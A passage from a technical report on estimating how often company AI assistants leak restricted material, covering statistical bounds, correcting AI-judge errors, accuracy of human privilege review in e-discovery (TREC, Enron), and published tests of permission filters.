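Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, still sample from the model but focus on partly written replies that seem likely to end in the rare failure. On safety tasks, they report more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling gives. Such methods also need a fair scoring rule, because an estimate of zero may be close to the true rate in absolute terms and still be badly misleading. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

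These methods could help answer a narrow question, such as how often a model will reveal a bonus figure already in its context, but they are less useful for a whole assistant. The first two rely on the model's internal workings, which a company that buys an assistant often can't inspect. And if a wrong access list lets the sales analyst open the bonus memo, a reply containing the figures isn't a rare event.

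A low leak rate for single queries may also be a poor guide to how much someone who keeps trying can learn. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents attempting a dangerous task with several steps. In one example, the agent has failed all ten trials at each of four steps, and the evaluators want 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. These results support that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress. An employee who pieces together a restructuring plan over several conversations is more like the agent that keeps its progress, since a refusal doesn't erase what the employee has already learned.

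### What a margin of error is worth

Some e-discovery researchers think that lawyers put too much faith in these calculations. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, object to phrases such as "margin of error of ±5% at a 95% confidence level." They say the speaker usually means a random sample of 385. The phrasing intimidates people and implies that the sample measures recall to within five points, when the real margin is several times larger. In their view, a sample of 385 or even 2,400 may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

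Their criticism is right about recall, as the interval from 41% to 83% shows. It has less force against a ceiling on the leak rate, because the auditor doesn't need to know how many restricted-source queries there were. Anyone can check the statement "We read 2,995 randomly chosen answers and found no leaks", and the ceiling of 0.1% follows from it if the reviewers' verdicts are correct.

Grossman and Cormack's other main objection, which is harder to answer with arithmetic, is that there is no limit to how far the estimate may be off if reviewers know or can guess how the original review treated a document. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues report that recall estimates from elusion samples were highly unreliable in an Irish lawsuit over a failed insurance company. Their explanation is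 that reviewers who know they are checking the discard pile have a reason to find little in it, so they apply a stricter standard of relevance than the original review did.

Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, use the same lawsuit to illustrate two ways of building blind assessments into the review itself. They aim to compare TAR with what a full manual review would have found, without evaluating the software on the same decisions that trained it. An auditor could mix the piles, as the Broiler Chicken protocol does, and add some known leaks, so that reviewers can't tell which of their verdicts will determine whether the assistant passes.

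Cormack and colleagues regard recall as useful mainly for comparing methods, and comparisons can need smaller samples. Suppose the auditor runs the same 1,000 scripted queries, each about a different file, on two versions of an assistant. The old version leaks on 30 and the new one on 18. If the results came from two separate sets of queries, a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. But because the queries are the same, the auditor can set aside the 16 on which both versions leaked. Of the other 16 leaks, the old version produced 14 and the new one 2. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time. Miller recommends such paired comparisons for language models. This one is good evidence that the new version leaks less on queries like these, although neither version's leak rate in ordinary use is known.

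## Errors made by reviewers and AI judges

An auditor who reads 2,995 answers and finds no leaks can claim an upper bound of 0.1% on the leak rate only if every verdict is right, and reviewers are not that consistent. Oard and Webber cite a study in which TREC assessors who judged the same documents twice contradicted their first verdicts about 15% of the time.

An estimate can be wrong because the auditor read only some of the answers, which is sampling error, or because some of the verdicts are wrong, which is measurement error. Oard and Webber combine them in one formula:

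mean squared error = rate × (1 − rate) ÷ *n* + bias²

Here *n* is the sample size, and the bias is the gap between the true rate and the rate the reviewers would report if they read everything. A larger sample reduces the sampling error but not the bias.

The bias is much worse when leaks are rare. Suppose the example company's reviewers catch every leak but wrongly call one harmless answer in 1,000 a leak. If they read all 200,000 answers, they would report about 320 leaks when there were 120. If half the answers were leaks, the same error rate would lead them to report 100,100 leaks instead of 100,000. Harmless answers at the company outnumber leaks by more than 1,600 to one, so even very careful reviewers can report more false leaks than real ones.

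### Measurement error in the TREC privilege collection

In *Assessing the reliability and reusability of an E-discovery privilege test collection*, Vinjumur, Oard and Paik (2014) asked which kind of error was the bigger problem in the privilege task of TREC's 2010 Legal Track. Vinjumur's 2018 dissertation, *Predictive Coding Techniques with Manual Review to Identify Privileged Documents in E-Discovery*, gives the details.

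Lawyers from a document review firm judged the 6,766 sampled emails, each together with its attachments. The task's Topic Authority, a senior privilege attorney, reviewed only 536 of them again: 237 that participating teams had appealed, 76 on which two readings had produced different verdicts, and 223 that the organisers had picked at random. The first reviewers' verdicts stood for the other 92%.

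The 223 randomly selected emails give the best estimate of how often the reviewers were wrong. The senior attorney overturned 51 of the reviewers' verdicts on them (23%). These were 20 of the 62 "privileged" verdicts (32%) and 31 of the 161 "not privileged" ones (19%). A "privileged" verdict was therefore more likely to be wrong, but the reviewers missed more privileged emails than they wrongly flagged.

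To see how much such errors mattered, the researchers calculated the recall of the five submitted searches with the reviewers' verdicts and again with the senior attorney's. The reviewers' verdicts gave somewhat higher recall on the random emails but lower recall on all 536. The intervals were so wide that chance could explain either difference.

For sampling error, the researchers tested whether the collection could fairly score a search that had not helped to define its strata. They removed three of the five submissions one at a time, each time merging the strata that only that submission had separated and recalculating the scores. The estimates stayed the same. The interval for the removed submission's precision widened, but they saw no similar effect on recall.

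The study concluded that measurement error was a larger problem than sampling error. That seems right for this collection, because so many verdicts were not reviewed a second time and the errors were not evenly balanced. But the study did not put the two errors on a common scale, and its test of sampling error covered only the reuse of the collection, not all the uncertainty from reading a sample.

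When teams appealed a "not privileged" verdict, the senior attorney overturned it 42% of the time, compared with 19% for the random emails. For "privileged" verdicts the figures were 34% and 32%, so the teams were no better than chance at spotting those mistakes. Teams also had no reason to appeal errors that improved their scores. If a company lets its vendor contest verdicts, the vendor will contest answers marked as leaks but not the leaks that reviewers missed, so the measured leak rate will fall even if the reviewers' errors were balanced. The auditor should also have someone recheck a random sample of the answers that reviewers cleared.

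### Correcting the count

An AI judge, a language model that decides whether an answer contains a leak, can read the company's whole log. This removes sampling error for the month but leaves measurement error. Suppose the company's judge flags 95% of leaks (its sensitivity) and clears 99.5% of harmless answers (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leak** | 114 | 6 | 120 |
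| **No leak** | 999 | 198,881 | 199,880 |
| **Total** | 1,113 | 198,887 | 200,000 |

The judge flags 0.56% of answers, more than nine times the true leak rate of 0.06%, and only about one in ten flagged answers actually contains a leak.

The standard correction comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the algebra. Flags come from leaks that the judge catches and from harmless answers that it wrongly flags:

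flag rate = sensitivity × leak rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − leak rate)

Solving for the leak rate gives:

leak rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the company, the corrected rate is (0.005567 + 0.995 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.995 − 1), or 0.06%. The correction works perfectly when the auditor knows the judge's exact error rates. The next table shows the result when the true specificity is 99.5% but the auditor assumes a slightly different value.

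| Specificity the auditor assumes | Corrected leak rate | Corrected number of leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 99.4% | −0.046% | −92 |
| 99.5% | 0.060% | 120 |
| 99.6% | 0.166% | 331 |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point is enough to make the corrected count of leaks negative. A mistake about sensitivity matters much less. If the auditor believes sensitivity is 90%, the corrected count is 127.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens when a judge is little better than chance. Here the denominator is 0.945, large enough to avoid that problem. But the numerator is a flag rate of 0.557% minus a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, so a small error in either rate can exceed the difference of 0.057 percentage points.

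### How many labels the correction needs

An auditor estimates a judge's error rates by having people label some of the answers and comparing their labels with the judge's. In a sample of 1,000 harmless answers, a judge with 99.5% specificity would wrongly flag about five and one with 99.4% specificity about six, a difference too small for the auditor to tell the two judges apart.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Let θ be the leak rate, *p* the flag rate, *S* the sensitivity and *C* the specificity. The judge reads *n* answers, and people label *m*₀ harmless answers and *m*₁ leaks. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately:

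[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + (1 − θ)² × *C*(1 − *C*) ÷ *m*₀ + θ² × *S*(1 − *S*) ÷ *m*₁] ÷ (*S* + *C* − 1)²

At a leak rate of 0.06%, θ² is less than one in two million, so uncertainty about sensitivity adds almost nothing to the uncertainty of the corrected estimate, which depends almost entirely on the number of labelled harmless answers. To estimate the leak rate to within 40% of its value, the company would need people to label about 370,000 harmless answers to measure the judge's specificity well enough, even if the judge read the whole log. People could get the same precision without a judge by reading about 40,000 answers themselves. The correction requires more labelling here because the judge's false alarms are so much more common than leaks.

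It is more worthwhile for common properties. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a judge with a specificity of 70% and a sensitivity of 90% marks 30% of answers as correct, and about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than ten percentage points. They also suggest labelling a small pilot set first, perhaps ten answers of each type, and dividing the remaining labels according to the judge's errors on it. But the company's judge would usually raise no false alarms in a pilot of ten harmless answers.

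*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, which GPT-5.4 had sorted into similar and not similar. On 164 pairs that people had also labelled, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The researchers recalculated each corrected figure 10,000 times, drawing a new selection of papers and new plausible error rates each time, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This is a sound way to report a judge-based rate, but the specificity came from 91 correct verdicts out of 94, so the true value could be from about 91% to 99%. That range would make the interval useless for a leak rate of 0.06%.

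Lee and colleagues cut their interval off at zero, since a rate can't be negative. A reader could mistake the resulting zero for evidence that the assistant doesn't leak. An auditor who gets a negative estimate should report that the judge is not accurate enough to measure the rate.

### When nothing is flagged

A judge can also make an assistant look safe by missing leaks. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge of agents that carry out transactions for customers recognised only about a fifth of the known defect patterns, and in one part of the study it flagged nothing. If such a judge reported defects in 10% of cases, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%. The paper presents this range as a rough illustration, because it measured the judge's sensitivity by pattern, while the correction needs sensitivity by conversational turn. An auditor would create the same mismatch by measuring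 sensitivity on individual restricted facts and applying it to whole answers.

The rule of three needs a similar adjustment. If a reviewer catches only some of the leaks, a clean sample rules out less:

upper limit = (3 ÷ *n*) ÷ sensitivity

If an AI judge catches one leak in five and flags none of 3,000 answers, the upper bound on the leak rate is 0.5%. The bound would be 0.1% if the judge caught every leak. For a human reviewer who catches 80% of leaks and also flags none of the 3,000, the bound is 0.125%. That reviewer would need to read about 3,750 answers without flagging any to bring it down to 0.1%.

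Real leaks are too rare to measure a reviewer's sensitivity, so the auditor can write 100 leaking answers, mix them with the other answers under review, and count how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 90, sensitivity is probably between 82% and 95%. The invented leaks need to include vague approximations and revealing refusals, because a test made up only of direct quotations would make the reviewer's sensitivity look higher than it is.

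### Evidence on AI judges

Srivastav and colleagues checked the AI judge that scored their experiments, GPT-4.1-Nano, against three experts in machine-learning security. The experts read the same 30 answers, drawn from both datasets and all the methods and user roles, without knowing the judge's verdicts or which method had produced each answer. They agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The judge matched the experts' majority verdict on 29 of the 30 answers.

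Agreement in 29 out of 30 cases is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 83% to 99.9%. This result can't show whether the judge's specificity is 99.5% or 95%. That uncertainty mattered less for Srivastav and colleagues because every system in their main comparison leaked in at least 6% of answers.

They also rescored one experiment with a judge from another company, Mistral-Small-4. With the new judge, the trained model's leak rate was 4.45% instead of 6.28%, and the untrained model's was 51.18% instead of 46.52%. Training greatly reduced leaks according to both judges' scores. But the 1.8-point difference between the judges on the trained model is 30 times the example company's entire leak rate, so the company could not compare its figure with one that used a different judge.

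Judges have done worse on AI agents, which carry out tasks with email, calendars and other tools. In *SG KR AISI Agent Evaluation Data Leakage 2026* (2026), the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents leak data during ordinary work. TinyFish's summary, *agents that complete the task can still leak*, reports that people and the AI judge disagreed on 18% of safety scores at both institutes, about three times as often as they disagreed on whether the agent had done the task correctly. The disagreement rate doesn't show whether the people or the judge were right, but a judge that differs from people this often can't measure a rate far below 1%.

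The institutes recommend giving judges more granular criteria. Srivastav and colleagues did something similar during training. Their judge compared an answer with one restricted fact at a time and labeled any match as exact, paraphrased or approximate. This makes verdicts easier to check, but each comparison adds a chance of a false alarm. If the judge compares each answer with 50 facts and has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm on each, it will wrongly flag about 0.5% of harmless answers.

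### Sending every flag to an expert

The company can avoid most of the error from imperfect specificity by having an expert read every answer the judge flags. False alarms then take up the expert's time but don't inflate the measured leak rate. At 25 answers an hour, reading the 1,113 flagged answers takes about 45 hours. If the expert judges them all correctly, 114 are leaks.

The expert also needs to read a random sample of the unflagged answers, because the judge misses some leaks. Reading 3,000 takes another 120 hours and will probably turn up no leaks. If so, the ceiling is about 199 leaks for the unflagged answers and 313 for the month. Reading about 6,900 and finding none would lower the monthly ceiling to 200, or 0.1%, for a total of roughly 320 hours. These times could be far off, because Oard and Webber report review speeds from 12.3 to 67.5 documents an hour on different topics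 in one exercise.

The expert should read flagged and unflagged answers mixed together, as in the Broiler Chicken protocol, because someone who knows that nine in ten flags are wrong may dismiss flagged answers too quickly.

Experts also make mistakes. According to Oard and Webber, Grossman and Cormack re-examined disputed relevance verdicts from TREC 2009 and found that the senior attorneys had clearly broken their own guidelines in about 5% of them. If an expert reviewing the company's flagged answers mistook 5% of the leaks for harmless answers and 5% of the harmless answers for leaks, they would report 158 leaks instead of 114, because most flagged answers are harmless. Disputed documents are harder to judge than most, so 5% may be too high, but rereading the 158 supposed leaks would take only about six hours.

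### Second readings

Double labelling is more thorough: two people read every answer independently, and an expert settles their disagreements. For 4,113 answers, this adds about 165 hours, plus the expert's time. If each reader misses 20% of leaks and their misses are unrelated, they will both miss the same leak only 4% of the time. The benefit is smaller when both readers misunderstand the same policy or overlook the same kind of paraphrase.

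The company should be careful about how it reports agreement between them. Suppose each reader marks three answers in 3,000 as leaks, but they never choose the same one. They still agree on 99.8% of the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In this case it is approximately zero. Across the studies of relevance that Oard and Webber collected, kappa averaged about 0.4.

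Double-reading only part of the work takes less time. Ahmadia and colleagues say that a senior reviewer commonly rechecks 5% to 15% of each person's verdicts. For 3,000 unflagged answers, a 10% check takes about 12 hours. It can reveal a reviewer who has misunderstood the instructions, but it will rarely find a missed leak, because the 300 rechecked answers probably won't contain one.

They also recommend reviewing the sample in two passes. Reviewers first judge each document without knowing how the original review classified it. They then see the original classification wherever it conflicts with theirs, and may change their minds. The team logs each change and calculates a "self-overturn" rate. The second pass catches careless mistakes and adds little work, since reviewers reread only the documents where the classifications conflict.

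For an assistant, however, a second pass that covers only conflicts can remove leaks from the count but never add any. The assistant treated every released answer as safe, so a conflict arises only when the reviewer has called one a leak. The auditor should therefore also give reviewers some of the answers they cleared, especially those that the AI judge flagged, and report the leak rate from both passes.

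People may also change their verdicts because someone has argued persuasively. In TREC's 2009 relevance exercise, teams explained their appeals to the senior attorneys and won 78% of them. In 2010 the organisers removed the explanations and the success rate fell to 38%. Oard and Webber suggest that the explanations may have pointed out content the attorneys had overlooked, or changed their idea of relevance. An auditor can't easily tell these two effects apart afterwards, so it is worth keeping the blind verdicts on file.

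### Combining many AI labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses an AI judge to sharpen an estimate that still rests on human verdicts. People label a random sample, and the judge labels both that sample and the rest of the log. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives a version called PPI++:

leak rate = human leak rate in sample + λ × (judge's flag rate in log − judge's flag rate in sample)

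The auditor chooses λ, the weight given to the judge, to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose people find three leaks in a sample of 4,000 answers, a rate of 0.075%. The judge flags 0.65% of the sample but only 0.56% of the whole log, so the sample probably contains slightly too many suspicious answers by chance. With the company's judge, the best λ is about 0.1, which lowers the estimate to 0.066%.

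Reading the 4,000 answers takes 160 hours. The judge reduces the human reading needed for a given precision by only about a tenth, because nine in ten of its flags are wrong. A judge with a specificity of 99.99% would reduce it by about four-fifths, from 40,000 answers to roughly 8,000 in the earlier example. Better judges could therefore greatly reduce the reading an audit requires, but only if they almost never raise false alarms.

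*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a closely related method. That method uses the human labels to predict what a person would say about each answer the judge has labelled, averages those predictions, and adds their average error on the human-labelled sample. With yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, the two methods give almost the same result.

Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered estimates can be biased when the human-labelled sample doesn't resemble the log, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. An auditor could then measure sensitivity on scripted leaks and specificity on ordinary answers, but those rates can change. Suppose an update stops the assistant from quoting exact bonuses but not from giving rough approximations, which the judge often misses. The judge's sensitivity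 falls, and an auditor who uses the old rate will underestimate the remaining leaks. The company should therefore label new answers after any major update.

### Letting reviewers see restricted material

A reviewer can't recognise an approximate bonus figure as a leak without knowing the real one. Srivastav and colleagues therefore gave the restricted facts to their experts and their AI judge. A company that gives its auditors only the assistant's answers will miss leaks that look like ordinary conversation.

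Anyone who checks for leaks must therefore be allowed to see the material that might have leaked, but few employees are allowed to see everything. The head of personnel could check answers about pay, and a company lawyer could check those about lawsuits. A person or program must first decide which files each answer might have come from, and a leak sent to the wrong reviewer will probably pass as harmless. The auditor can test this sorting by adding invented leaks from each owner's files to the answers.

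An AI judge also needs access to the restricted files. Its prompts will contain passages from them, and its explanations may repeat those passages, so the company has to protect the judge's logs as carefully as the original files. Otherwise the sales analyst who couldn't open the bonus memo might find its figures in the audit report.

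## How accurate privilege review has proved

A company whose assistant withholds restricted material 97% of the time may want to compare that with how well people do a similar job. Published measurements of document review go back to 1985, when the lawyers and paralegals in Blair and Maron's experiment thought they had found 75% of the relevant documents but had found about 20%. Ahmadia and colleagues describe them as experienced people who knew the records well but had only keyword searches to work with.

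Few lawyers checked their own results in the following decades. A 2007 commentary from the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, still described statistical quality checks as "relatively unknown" in typical reviews. Human assessors who read every document still missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant ones, according to a 2011 study by Grossman and Cormack that Ahmadia and colleagues cite. A federal court first approved review by machine learning in 2012, partly because the party proposing it had promised quality checks.

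### The TREC privilege task

In TREC's 2010 privilege task, teams looked for messages that lawyers could withhold under attorney-client privilege, work-product protection (which covers material prepared for litigation) or a similar rule. They had to search all 455,449 messages in a collection from the energy company Enron, not only the responsive ones. Cormack and colleagues estimated that 20,176 were privileged.

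Two teams submitted five lists. Cleary-Backstop, a joint team that included the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, submitted four, and the e-discovery company Integreon submitted one. Cleary-Backstop designed its two broad lists to include anything potentially privileged. It made two versions of each kind of list, one of which took account of the links between emails and their attachments.

| List | Messages flagged | Recall | Precision |
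|---|---|---|---|
| **Cleary-Backstop, broad, links ignored** | 54,927 | 72% | 26% |
| **Cleary-Backstop, broad, links used** | 42,560 | 63% | 30% |
| **Cleary-Backstop, narrow, links ignored** | 13,737 | 27% | 40% |
| **Cleary-Backstop, narrow, links used** | 12,554 | 20% | 33% |
| **Integreon** | 2,961 | 7% | 49% |

The broad lists found far more privileged messages than the narrow ones, but about seven in ten of the messages they flagged were not privileged. Even the list with the highest recall missed about 5,750 privileged messages, though its elusion (the share of unflagged messages that were privileged) looked low at 1.4%.

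None of the lists came from a full privilege review. Cleary-Backstop reported spending 12.5 hours preparing each of its lists and reading 1,500 documents. Integreon reported spending 31 hours and reading 25 documents. In a real case, lawyers would have read the flagged messages before withholding them. The recall figures therefore show what a fairly quick search could find in 2010.

### How well the reviewers did

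Reviewers' judgments of the sampled messages are better evidence of how well lawyers recognise privilege. A document review firm assessed 703 of the messages twice. The two assessments agreed on 87% of them, mostly messages marked "not privileged" both times. The firm judged 146 messages privileged at least once, but only 55 of those (38%) both times. The same person may have made both assessments of some messages.

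The senior attorney in charge of the task overturned 37% of the appealed verdicts and 29% of the others he reviewed. The 29% overstates the ordinary error rate because it includes messages on which the two assessments conflicted, and he overturned about half of the verdicts on those.

Of the 223 randomly selected messages, the senior attorney considered 73 privileged, and the first reviewers had caught 42 of those. Their recall was therefore 58%, with an interval from about 45% to 69%. This estimate is rough because most of the selected messages came from the small part of the collection that at least one list had flagged.

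Errors in the unflagged part could matter more because it was much larger. The senior attorney rechecked 40 unflagged messages that the reviewers had called not privileged, and judged two of them (5%) to be privileged. If 5% of the whole unflagged part were privileged in the same way, the collection would contain about 20,000 more privileged messages than Cormack and colleagues estimated, and the highest recall in the table would fall from 72% to about 36%. Two messages are too few to establish this, and the true share could be anywhere from 0.6% to 17%. Even 0.6% would lower that recall to about 64%.

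Senior lawyers disagree with each other too. Vinjumur later had two senior attorneys review some of the same Enron emails. Among the emails that both attorneys decided, at least one called 27 privileged, and they agreed on 15 of these (56%). They agreed that the other 62 were not privileged.

In the same experiment, Vinjumur tested a screen that highlighted words and dates associated with privilege and showed each sender's and recipient's job. Measured against one senior attorney's verdicts, recall rose for all four reviewers whose results could be scored, but precision fell for three of them. There was no sign that they worked faster. Some of the improvement may have come from differences between the two sets of emails, because everyone used the new screen on one set and a plain screen on the other. Five of the six participants said the information about people was the most useful part,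 which makes sense because privilege depends heavily on who wrote an email and who received it.

### Keyword lists and trained classifiers

Lawyers often use keywords to decide which documents to check for privilege. A typical list contains the names of attorneys and law firms, along with words such as "counsel". *An Empirical Study of the Application of Machine Learning and Keyword Terms* (Gronvall, Keeling and colleagues, 2019) tested such a list on a real case with 8,715,165 documents. Attorneys had reviewed all of them and marked 536,788 (about 6%) as privileged.

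The list had more than 5,500 terms and matched about 2.5 million documents. Its recall was 94.7% and its precision 20.4%. It missed about 28,000 privileged documents, fewer than one in 200 of those it didn't match.

The 359 terms with a precision between 31% and 40% together matched 82% of the privileged documents. Another 1,717 terms, almost a third of the list, each had a precision below 1% and together matched about 1% of the privileged documents. Some broad terms were more precise than lawyers might expect. For example, about half of the documents containing a word beginning with "counsel" were privileged.

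The researchers also trained a logistic regression classifier on about 14,600 documents that attorneys had labelled, to score how likely each document was to be privileged. Whether it beat the keywords depended on how much recall the lawyers wanted. At 50% precision, the classifier found 57% of the privileged documents, compared with 47% for the most precise keywords. But at about 95% recall, its precision fell to 10%, and it would have flagged about five million documents, roughly twice as many as the keyword list.

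These results come from one confidential case, and the researchers worked for a consulting firm and a law firm that handle such reviews. They also treated the attorneys' labels as correct when measuring recall. If the attorneys overlooked a privileged document, it counted as not privileged, so missing it did not lower recall for either the keywords or the classifier.

A keyword search is only the first step, and the lawyers who read the matches will miss some privileged documents too. Gronvall and colleagues say that privileged documents typically go through several rounds of review. Rechecking those documents can correct mistaken claims of privilege, but it can't recover a document that the keywords or the first reader missed.

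After a keyword search, lawyers can use a classifier to reduce the number of matches they read. In one project described in *CNN Application in Detection of Privileged Documents in Legal Document Review* (2021), a neural network let reviewers find 90% of the privileged documents that matched "attorney" by reading about 40% of the matches. The 90% doesn't account for privileged documents without the keyword.

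### Why lawyers want 100% recall

Lawyers accept that a search for relevant documents will miss some, but Gronvall and colleagues observe that lawyers are reluctant to accept less than 100% recall when software screens for privilege. Vinjumur also found lawyers unwilling to trust fully automatic privilege review. For AI assistants, Bhatt and colleagues similarly reject access filters that work only with some probability.

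The caution is understandable because one disclosed memo can reveal a party's legal strategy and may have further legal consequences, while one missing relevant document often makes little difference. But a lawyer who rejects software because it misses 5% of privileged documents may be comparing it with a manual review that misses far more. The TREC reviewers missed about 42% of the privileged messages in the random selection, although they were volunteering their firm's time and had less at stake than lawyers protecting a client.

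Software can also add to a manual review without replacing any of it. The classifier in the 2019 study found 11,090 of the privileged documents that the keyword list had missed, about two-fifths of the total missed. To find them, lawyers would have had to read 89,687 extra documents, or about eight for each privileged one. In another case, Gronvall and colleagues used a classifier to find more than 100 privileged documents that a carefully checked keyword list had missed because someone had left out a law firm's name.

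### Generative AI

Generative AI can follow written instructions without thousands of labelled examples. In an early test in 2023, Baron and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 on the deliberative-process privilege, which lets US government agencies withhold opinions and recommendations made before a decision. GPT-3.5 did no better than older classifiers, though its explanations seemed helpful.

*To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) tested newer models on the same privilege, using 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House documents. Experts had labelled 29% of the sentences as deliberative. One was a suggestion to add a child-care corps to AmeriCorps, a national service programme. An estimate of how many prisoners were wrongly receiving benefits was not deliberative, because it reported a fact.

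The researchers compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive commercial model, with Qwen3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on an agency's own computer. The first two rows below show an earlier study's results for classifiers trained on labelled sentences.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| **Logistic regression** | 72% | 62% |
| **BERT, an older language model** | 71% | 73% |
| **Qwen, simple question** | 46% | 71% |
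| **Qwen, with reasoning steps** | 75% | 54% |
| **Qwen, with reasoning steps and five difficult examples** | 80% | 54% |
| **Qwen, with reasoning steps, a critic and a judge** | 48% | 54% |
| **Gemini, simple question** | 81% | 55% |

The best generative results had higher recall but lower precision than those of the older classifiers. At 80% recall, Qwen missed about 260 of the 1,291 deliberative sentences and wrongly flagged about 870 others. The older classifiers may have had an advantage, because their training and test sentences could come from the same person's files. On the batch that was hardest for the older classifiers, Qwen's best version reached 75% recall, compared with 60% for logistic regression and 57% for BERT.

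The same Qwen model's recall rose from 46% to 80% when its instructions explained the legal test, required step-by-step reasoning and included examples. But recall fell sharply when a second copy of the model criticised the first one's answer and a third settled disagreements. When the third copy agreed with the second, it removed 476 correct flags and added only 129. Extra checks on an assistant could cause the same problem if one check can release an answer that another has blocked.

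The test is only a partial guide to privilege review in lawsuits. The models saw one sentence at a time, without the rest of the document, and much stronger models were available by the end of 2026. Attorney-client privilege also depends on facts that may not be in the document, such as whether a recipient was a lawyer or whether the client later showed the advice to an outsider. Gronvall and colleagues cite at least 24 ways a party can lose a privilege. A more capable model can't account for such an event unless someone tells it what happened.

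Ahmadia and colleagues cite a more impressive result for relevance review, in which a generative system had 96% recall, compared with about 55% for human reviewers. The 96% comes from *Beyond the Bar*, in which Omrani, Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 in a live lawsuit on a collection of 133,638 documents. GPT-4's precision was 60%. The researchers based its instructions on the guidance that senior attorneys had written for the human reviewers, but left out the section on attorney-client privilege. The human reviewers did mark documents for privilege, but the study didn't examine those decisions.

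The comparison also has weaknesses as a test of relevance. The senior attorneys who decided the correct answers could see both the human reviewers' verdicts and GPT-4's output, so a persuasive explanation from GPT-4 could have influenced their decisions. Most of the researchers worked for Relativity, which was developing the system as a commercial product, and three of them co-wrote the article by Ahmadia and colleagues. The result justifies testing generative AI on privilege, but it doesn't show how many privileged documents it would miss.

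### Comparing an assistant with this record

The example company's assistant has a withholding recall of 97%, higher than any of these figures for privilege. If it missed restricted material as often as the 2019 keyword list missed privileged documents, it would leak about 210 times a month instead of 120. With the highest recall in the TREC table, it would leak about 1,140 times a month.

Most of the assistant's decisions should be easier than a lawyer's, so this doesn't show that the assistant is better. A privilege reviewer has to interpret each document, while a permission filter usually only has to check an access list. A filter that missed 5% of restricted files despite correct lists would be badly broken, even if it compared well with a keyword search.

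The assistant also can't raise its recall the way lawyers do. A keyword screen with 20% precision is useful because lawyers read the matches and release the harmless ones, but normally nobody reviews an assistant's refusals. If the company's assistant had 20% precision and still correctly withheld 3,880 answers, it would also wrongly refuse or trim more than 15,000 others each month, compared with 1,960 now.

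The privilege results are more relevant where an assistant's controls depend on judgment. The result of an output check may depend on whether "a little over $18,000" reveals a bonus, and a file's owner may have to decide whether a sales analyst should have had access. If two senior attorneys agree on only 56% of the emails that either considers privileged, a company shouldn't assume that two of its managers will agree about every leak. The company could have two people judge the same borderline answers before deciding how accurate an AI judge needs to be.

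The company could also measure a human baseline directly. It could give experienced staff the 385 scripted queries, the relevant files and the role of each person asking, and have them write replies. The file owners would then judge the staff's replies and the assistant's together, without knowing which were which. This would adapt TREC's blind review to the assistant's task. The staff would probably be more careful because they knew it was a test, so their recall might be higher than on an ordinary working day.

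## What tests of AI assistants have found

Published results range from no forbidden material in 200,000 attempts to leaks in more than half of cases. Much of the difference depends on what the model was given. In some tests, a permission filter removes restricted material before it reaches the model, while in others the model receives everything and has to withhold the restricted material itself. The tests described here all used invented or adapted data, so none of them measures the leak rate of an assistant in use at a real organisation.

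### Systems that filter first

In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, permission checks that ran before ranking kept forbidden items out of all 200,000 contexts. If the contexts were independent, the exact 95% interval for the exposure rate runs from zero to 0.002%. Searches with these checks also found more of the material users were entitled to see than an unrestricted search did, probably because forbidden items no longer took up places in the results.

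Filtering results by permission after a search can prevent leaks but make the search nearly useless. *Securing the Agent* (2026) tested a search index shared by several organisations whose texts were almost identical. With no filter, 52% of queries retrieved another organisation's material. A filter applied after the search removed all of it, but as the index grew from 100 passages to 50,000, the share of wanted passages among the first five results fell from 100% to 0.2%. Most likely, the search returned a limited number of passages, nearly all from other organisations, and the filter then removed them. Databases that apply permissions during the search avoid this problem.

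The difference between early and late filters is sometimes too small for a test to establish. Budigi and Sirigiri measured leaks in two of 1,000 queries with a late filter (0.2%, with an interval from 0.02% to 0.7%) and in none of 1,000 with a database filter (an interval from zero to 0.4%). That difference alone could easily be due to chance. A better reason to prefer the database filter is that the bug they simulated can't occur there.

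All these tests treat the configured permissions as correct, so they can't detect oversharing. *Context Kubernetes* (2026), which describes software for supplying company documents to AI agents, acknowledges that its result of zero leaks "holds by construction", because the filter and the definition of a leak use the same table of roles. When someone left one field out of the prototype's configuration, sales agents received personnel policy in most queries, and every permission check still passed.

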